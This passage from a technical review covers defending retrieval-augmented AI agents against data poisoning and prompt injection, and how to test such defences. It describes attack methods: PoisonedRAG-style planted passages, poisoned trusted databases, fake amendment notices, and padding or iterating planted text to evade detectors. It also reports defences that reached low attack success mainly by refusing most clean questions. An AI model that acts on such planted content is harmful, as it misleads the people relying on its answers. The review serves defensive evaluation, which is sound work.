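Park and colleagues point out that the strongest practical defence, restricting an agent to well-established sources, does the most harm when the agent needs recent information. A security agent investigating an old flaw such as Log4Shell loses little under this restriction. For a flaw disclosed yesterday, the only information may be in blog posts and discussion threads that anyone could have written.

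Labels can make the problem worse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which data picks up so many labels that they no longer distinguish anything. The rules can also become very strict. An example policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) permits no irreversible action when an instruction comes from retrieved content, and it sends even requests to read data to a human reviewer, which creates a queue of requests waiting for review.

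One reply is that many companies already require a person to approve every sensitive action, so labels can give an agent more freedom. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, using AgentDojo and o3-mini. An agent that needed approval for every sensitive action completed 24.3% of tasks without human help. FIDES completed 50.1%, and their system, Prudentia, which tells the planning model about the rules in advance, completed 59.1%. This answers the objection for companies that already review every sensitive action, but not for those that let agents act freely, because earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks than unrestricted agents.

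Prudentia can also ask a person to approve data instead of individual actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Fewer requests should reduce the fatigue that leads people to click "yes" without reading. But one careless approval lets through all ten actions, so the person needs to know who wrote the email and whether anything else confirms what it says.

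Software can sometimes approve a value without a person. *Secure-CUA* (2026) proposes deciding what an agent may accept from an untrusted source before the agent reads it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies a similar idea to the name of a software package. The system uses a fixed rule to compare the name on the page with an expectation formed from trusted information. A second language model would be a weaker check, because an attacker could choose a name worded to persuade the model. With the fixed rule, an attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get an arbitrary name accepted.

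This works well when the agent already has a reason to expect a particular value. It does little for the sanitiser question, where the permitted answers are "yes" and "no", because an attacker's false answer is also a permitted one. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *APPA*. Their system lets a temporary copy of the agent read untrusted data and return only a value from a fixed set, so that the main agent can keep working, but a compromised copy can still return a false value from that set.

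APPA also tells a blocked agent what could make the action acceptable, such as completing a missing step or getting approval for that one call. Agents using APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. This works much better than stopping the agent when an action is blocked, although the result applies only to the attacks and policies the researchers tested.

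Park and colleagues recommend that an agent look for more evidence, treat an unconfirmed claim as provisional, or refer the decision to a person. Given these options, strict rules prevent action only when a fresh fact comes from a single source that anyone can edit and the action has serious consequences and can't be undone. The threshold would usually forbid acting then too. The agent can still read the new report, draft a fix and test it on an isolated machine while it waits for confirmation.

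### A poisoned source that the rules trust

In an example from Costa and colleagues, results from a corporate database are labelled trusted and results from a web search untrusted. The attacked code graph was a corporate database, but anyone with the shared login could edit it. The software would therefore label the fake sanitiser as trusted and let the agent release the application. This would not violate the system's guarantee, which applies only if attackers cannot alter data from trusted sources. Kolluri and colleagues also exclude attacks embedded in trusted sources.

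Agent-Sentry has the same gap. It resets its count of untrusted retrievals to zero at a trusted tool, so a false fact that an attacker entered into a company database through a public web form would have a count of zero.

A defender can narrow the gap by labelling a source according to who can write to it, not who owns it. The code graph then gets the trust level of the least trusted person or program with write access. If individual entries have reliable provenance, the software can label each one separately and keep more of the graph usable. Otherwise, the software should block the release until a check of the source code confirms that the sanitiser exists.

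## Testing whether a defence works

A rule that holds back a release until the source code confirms a fact will stop some planted entries, but also some legitimate work. To measure both effects, the defender has to attack a copy of the agent with and without the rule and compare the results.

### A test procedure

1. Write down what the attacker can read, what they can change and how many entries they may plant.
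2. Keep an untouched copy of the source, and ask the same questions of the clean and poisoned copies with the defence off and on.
3. Decide before the first run what counts as a successful attack, how to count refusals and how much clean accuracy the defence may cost.
4. Use the agent's real tools and word each question in several ways, since Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that either choice can change a model's acceptance of the same planted data from almost never to always.
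5. Include an attacker who knows the defence and can revise the planted text after each failure.
6. Save every complete answer and everything the model read.
7. Report the number of trials and a confidence interval with every rate.

The second step gives four sets of results, and leaving any out can mislead readers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. They then tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and has the model reconcile the rest with its own knowledge. The table shows how many responses contained the attacker's wrong answer.

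| Source | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

In the poisoned run, 60 answers contained the attacker's target answer, but the attack did not cause all of them, since 17 answers contained it even without an attack. TrustRAG removed the wrong answer from 20 of the 60 but introduced it in 20 others. A defence's net benefit is *P* − *J*, where *P* is the share of questions it rescues and *J* is the share it newly gets wrong, so the net benefit here is zero. Counting only the rescued questions would suggest that TrustRAG stopped a third of the attacks.

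Comparing the increases is also misleading. Poisoning added 43 wrong answers without TrustRAG and 31 with it, but the whole difference comes from TrustRAG giving 12 more wrong answers on the clean source.

Changing the scoring rule changed the result again. When the researchers read the 20 answers newly scored as wrong, only six endorsed the attacker's claim. The other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting it. A language model that judged all the saved answers for endorsement counted 11 successful attacks with TrustRAG and 35 without a defence. By the same measure, a prompt telling the answering model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of successful attacks from 35 to 61.

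A judge model needs checking too. In an audit of 100 answers, this judge's verdicts on endorsement matched human judgements for 64 of the 69 answers where it gave a definite verdict, but it gave no definite verdict on another 26. It also gave no definite verdict on whether 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers to clean questions were correct, so the test can't show whether TrustRAG is still useful when nobody is attacking.

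Saving complete answers lets researchers correct mistakes like one that Dahal and Xiong made. Their software at first kept only the first line of each answer from a defence adapted from RobustRAG. When they recovered the full text, the number of answers containing the attacker's claim rose from 23 to 60 with one planted passage per question, and from 26 to 91 with five.

### What zero successes in 30 trials proves

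Suppose an attack fails in all 30 trials against a new defence. If its true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

An attack that works almost one time in ten could therefore still fail 30 times in a row. If an agent then met that attack ten times in real use, the attack would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the defender would need 299 trials in which the attack never succeeds. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

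The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the cases the defender cares about. Asking one question 30 times gives little evidence about a different question. Different questions can also be related. Dahal and Xiong treated each group of ten questions as a unit when they calculated their intervals, because the questions in a group shared planted passages.

### A study of UK building rules

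The November 2026 master's thesis by He, the source of the manifest filter described earlier, follows most of this procedure. It tested one LightRAG system with one language model on an index of two official documents. The 150 questions covered provisions with checkable answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. He registered the hypotheses and pass marks before the first attack, froze the questions and ran every attack on a separate copy of the index.

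An attack succeeded only if the answer contained none of the required values, did contain the attacker's value and was not a refusal. The system answered each question three times, and the majority decided the outcome. He tried four attacks:

- Text poisoning planted five PoisonedRAG-style passages per question. It succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%.
- Graph poisoning planted five passages about something that several parts of the rules mention, such as hot water, with a false claim about where a rule applies. It succeeded on 22 questions, or 15%.
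- Fake amendment notices announced a change to a rule. He tried these in only three cases.
- An adaptive attacker wrote three sets of passages, each designed to get past one of the defences.

He had predicted that graph poisoning would do better than text poisoning. Text poisoning did better, but the gap is too small to establish that it is generally stronger. Planting more passages made the text attack more successful. Easier retrieval doesn't explain the improvement, because a single planted passage already reached the model every time but succeeded on only 11% to 16% of questions.

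The fake amendments exposed a flaw in the scoring. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current, but none counted as a successful attack. A typical answer gave the true stair width of 800 mm, then said that a 2026 amendment had replaced it with 900 mm. The scoring rule marked many such answers correct because they contained the true value, even though a person following them would build to the wrong figure.

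### Low attack success through refusal

The experiment covered all eight combinations of three defences. The manifest filter excludes passages from unapproved documents. The graph check removes relations that contradict a table of official values. The answer check uses a small model to compare each sentence of an answer with its cited sources. If the sources don't support a sentence, the check replaces the whole answer with advice to consult the original document.

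These tests used the graph attack on 72 questions and left the other 78 clean. In the table's column for correct answers to poisoned questions, a refusal counts as wrong. The last figure in the bottom row is derived from the effects the thesis reports for adding the graph check.

| Defences switched on | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
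|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Manifest and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Manifest and answer | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph and answer | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

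To pass, a defence had to at least halve the undefended attack success rate and bring it to 10% or lower, which here meant 7.9% or lower. Six of the seven defended configurations passed. But the four with the answer check passed by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and their clean accuracy fell by 58 to 74 percentage points. They also answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than the undefended system.

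The answer check never found a contradiction in the registered tests. Each time it withheld an answer, it did so because it could not confirm a sentence. LightRAG cites whole files, so the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. A system with more precise citations might do much better, so these results don't show how well answer checking works in general.

The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and the attack consisted mostly of false claims about where a rule applied, which cannot be checked against a table of numbers.

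Testing every combination also showed that the defences affected each other. The manifest filter raised the share of poisoned questions answered correctly by 43.5 percentage points when used alone, but by only 14.8 when the answer check was also on, because the check withheld many answers that the filter had made correct. Testing these two defences separately and adding up their benefits would have overstated their combined effect.

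### What the manifest filter seemed to cost

In a separate test on the clean index, the manifest filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The confidence interval included losses of up to 4.6 points, just within the 5-point limit set in advance. A variant that compared its results with those of a different graph search lost 32 points, so the good result applies to only one configuration.

That test could not reveal the filter's most likely drawback, because every document in the clean index was on the manifest. He therefore added a genuine 2026 amendment and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three of them correctly without the amendment, 17 when the amendment was in the index but not on the manifest, and 16 when it was on both.

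Excluding a legitimate document did no apparent harm, but only because its wording still reached the model through LightRAG's merged descriptions. Planted text got past the filter the same way. With the filter on, every attack that still succeeded did so in an answer that cited no planted passage.

The adaptive attacker in He's study did no better than the ordinary attack, but this result is less informative than it looks because the attacker never received the answer check's verdicts, which it was supposed to use to revise its text. The study also tested the defences only against graph poisoning, not against the text attack that had succeeded more often. The attack success rate of zero for all three defences, measured on 72 questions, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

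### The same attack success rate, but different usefulness

The invented results below are for two defences, each tested on 100 poisoned and 100 clean questions.

| Result | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned: attacker's answer | 2 | 2 |
| Poisoned: correct answer | 85 | 18 |
| Poisoned: other wrong answer | 8 | 0 |
| Poisoned: refused | 5 | 80 |
| Clean: correct answer | 90 | 25 |
| Clean: wrong answer | 7 | 1 |
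| Clean: refused | 3 | 74 |

Defences A and B both have an attack success rate of 2%. If a report leaves refusals out of its accuracy figures, B looks slightly better on poisoned questions, with 18 of 20 answers correct (90%) compared with 85 of 95 for A (89%). If the report counts all 100 questions, B's accuracy is 18% and A's is 85%.

B could still suit an agent that handles a few critical decisions a day and passes its refusals to an engineer. In an agent that answers thousands of routine questions, B would send about three quarters of the honest ones to a person. The defender can decide whether to use B only if the test report includes refusals and clean accuracy.

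### Planted text that is too easy to detect

A defence can also look effective because the test attack is easy to spot, as with PoisonedRAG, where each planted passage starts with the target question. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used planted text containing the question. Another five used text that stood out by its length or repetition.

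Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, and the retriever still fetched 93% of them. But RAGuard, a filter that checks how predictable a passage's text is and how closely it matches the question, missed 76% of them instead of 19%. In a medical collection, a detector that only counted words separated planted passages from genuine ones perfectly. If a sophisticated defence does no better than that detector, the test has not shown that it detects anything more than word counts.

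An overall detection score can hide a detector's failure at the threshold it uses. The researchers padded the planted medical passages to a normal length with shuffled words, then ran a detector they had trained. Its overall score (AUC) was still 0.95, but at the threshold it used, it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. It had missed none before the padding. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine documents would have reduced the misses to 32%. A defender therefore needs to know the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold they will use.

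How well a defence performs can also depend on the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the passages. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the answer contained the attacker's claim. With five, it caught none of 96 such cases, because planted passages filled all five places and left no gap between planted and genuine passages to detect.

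An attacker who can experiment will look for weaknesses like these. Kumar and Sahaym simulated such an attacker, who imitated genuine passages and could test each document against their detector up to 500 times. The detector missed 97.7% of the resulting documents, compared with 3% of documents that hadn't been adapted to evade it. Their tests used only 40 questions per collection, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

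### Shared benchmarks

Researchers have begun to test many attacks and defences under the same conditions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions, which contain more passages that give the correct answer.

Those extra passages made most attacks much less successful. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% in the medium-sized expansion. The ranking of attacks by success rate also changed. CorruptRAG's template version fell from 89% to 14%, while its rewritten version fell only from 88% to 50%. Detectors had little effect on most attacks, and defences that combined detection with other measures helped only partly.

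Other benchmarks cover different threats. SafeRAG includes noise, conflicting passages, covert advertising and text meant to stop the model from answering, according to *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026). *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced a test in which several attackers promote different false answers to the same question. The test excludes yes/no questions because they have too few wrong answers, so it doesn't cover the kind of question on which models almost always accepted the fake sanitiser.

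The broadest of these benchmarks leave out graph-based systems. A defender of a knowledge graph can borrow the benchmarks' methods but still has to build a test for the actual graph, its write paths and the agent's queries.

### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

The table shows published success rates for the same attack, PoisonedRAG, on Natural Questions without a defence.

| Test | What was particular about it | Attack success |
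|---|---|---|
| *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Four GPT models | 52% to 69% |
| Zhang and colleagues, standard set | Large public collection | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues, expanded set | More passages with the correct answer | 11% |
| Lu and colleagues | One planted document per question, small models, a tiny index | 30% to 46% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any wrong answer counted | 72.9% |
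| Dahal and Xiong, text match | Any mention of the attacker's answer counted | 92% |
| Dahal and Xiong, judge model | The same answers, counted only if they endorsed it | 59%, with another 25% uncertain |

A defence that reported 15% in one of these settings could be better or worse than one that reported 5% in another. It might even have done nothing, since the undefended rate on the expanded set was already 11%. Definitions of usefulness differ too. Yu and colleagues measure it by the share of clean questions the system answers, right or wrong. Comparing two defences fairly requires running both on the same questions, source, model and attacks, and scoring them by the same rule.

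### What to ask of a published claim

- What could the attacker change, how many entries did they plant, and how much genuine material competed with those entries?
- What was the attack success rate without the defence in the same round of tests? He found that restarting the system could change the outcome on 8 of 72 questions, so an older baseline may not be comparable.
- How many questions did the system refuse, and how many did it answer correctly out of all those asked, both clean and poisoned?
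- How often did the defence reject genuine material at the setting used? Twelve of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed did not say.
- What did the model have left to read? When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's original filter on PoisonedRAG passages, it removed 99% of those retrieved but left the model with no passages at all for 84 of 100 questions.
- Did the attacker know the defence, and could they revise the attack after a failure?
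- Did people check a sample of the automatic scores?
- How many different questions did the test include, and how wide are the confidence intervals?

If a paper omits a confidence interval but gives the number of successes and trials, a reader can calculate a rough one. The reader cannot work out missing figures for refusals or false alarms from the attack success rate, so a defender would have to run the test again before relying on the defence.
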